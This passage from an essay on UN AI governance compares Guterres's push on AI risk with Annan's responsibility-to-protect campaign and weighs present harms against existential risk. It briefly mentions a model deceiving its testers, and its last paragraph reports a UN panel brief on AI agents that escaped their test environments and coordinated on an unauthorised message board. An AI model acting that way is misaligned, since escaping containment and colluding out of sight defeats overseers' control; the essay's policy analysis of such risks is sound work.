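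Kofi Annan, who led the UN from 1997 to 2006, is the usual example of a Secretary-General who succeeded. In 1999 he challenged governments to agree on how to stop mass killings inside a country's borders, and many of them saw this as an excuse for powerful states to invade weaker ones. Canada set up a commission, which proposed a "responsibility to protect" in 2001, and in 2005 the world's leaders accepted a version that left any use of force to the Security Council. That took six years, and Guterres has had three and a half. Annan could also point to the killings in Rwanda and Srebrenica, whereas Guterres was warning about something that had not happened.

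There is some first-hand evidence that Guterres influenced the Compact. At the Carnegie Council event, Milambo thanked the Advisory Body and said that "a lot of work we look to is actually from the report itself". He was being polite, as one of the guests was a member of the body, but the remark makes sense because the body's interim report had appeared before the Compact's first draft. If negotiators relied on the experts whom Guterres chose, he influenced them in favour of a panel and a dialogue, since those experts had declined to recommend an agency.

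Natorski concludes more broadly that states still make the decisive choices on AI, from setting the agenda to carrying out what they agree, even where companies and campaigners take part. Guterres could raise human survival at a press conference, but he needed a government to put it into a draft, and he never found one to do so for the UN's texts on civilian AI.

### Present harm and future catastrophe

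There is a serious case that governments had their priorities right when they endorsed less than Guterres asked for.

When governments began to negotiate, the evidence for present harm from AI was much firmer than the evidence for existential risk, and most governments could do more about access to AI than about the safety of frontier models. A global system of control could also leave those who now lead in AI permanently in charge of it, much as the Soviet Union suspected the Baruch Plan would keep the United States in charge of atomic energy.

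Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. The argument also has support within the AI industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at Bletchley Park. The complaint has some basis, because the UN panel has limited time and must work within existing resources. Preparing a brief on one subject can delay a brief on another.

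People who warn of existential risk from AI and their critics often talk past each other because they use the same words for different things. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study, notes that the researcher Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence when she criticises the focus on existential risk. It also notes that Yoshua Bengio, on the other side, has used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as if they were synonyms. The study would reserve "existential" mainly for human extinction. Guterres adds to the confusion by also applying the word to inequality.

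The critics' concern about present harm is no reason to ignore a future catastrophe. Governments rarely reason that way about other dangers. In the Pact for the Future they promised to fight poverty and also warned that nuclear war could threaten humanity, and nobody suggested that either had displaced the other. A sentence about losing control of AI would not have taken computing power or training away from developing countries. Some practical measures help with both kinds of harm. Independent testing can reveal both that a model discriminates against job applicants and that it deceives its testers, and a country that can investigate a failure at a hospital is better prepared for a worse one. Countries with the fewest experts would also have the most trouble coping with a large accident.

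This reply is more convincing about wording than about spending. Naming the danger would have taken almost no money or political effort, but an inspectorate would have needed both, and many governments preferred to use them on access. It is reasonable to criticise governments for not naming the danger and still think they were right not to make such an agency their first demand.

In September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York, the panel that governments had created took up the subject they had left out, publishing a brief on the risk that AI agents will act against their instructions. The brief described how the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped their test environments and coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The subject was not among the three the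 panel had announced in July, but governments had left the panel free to choose its own topics.
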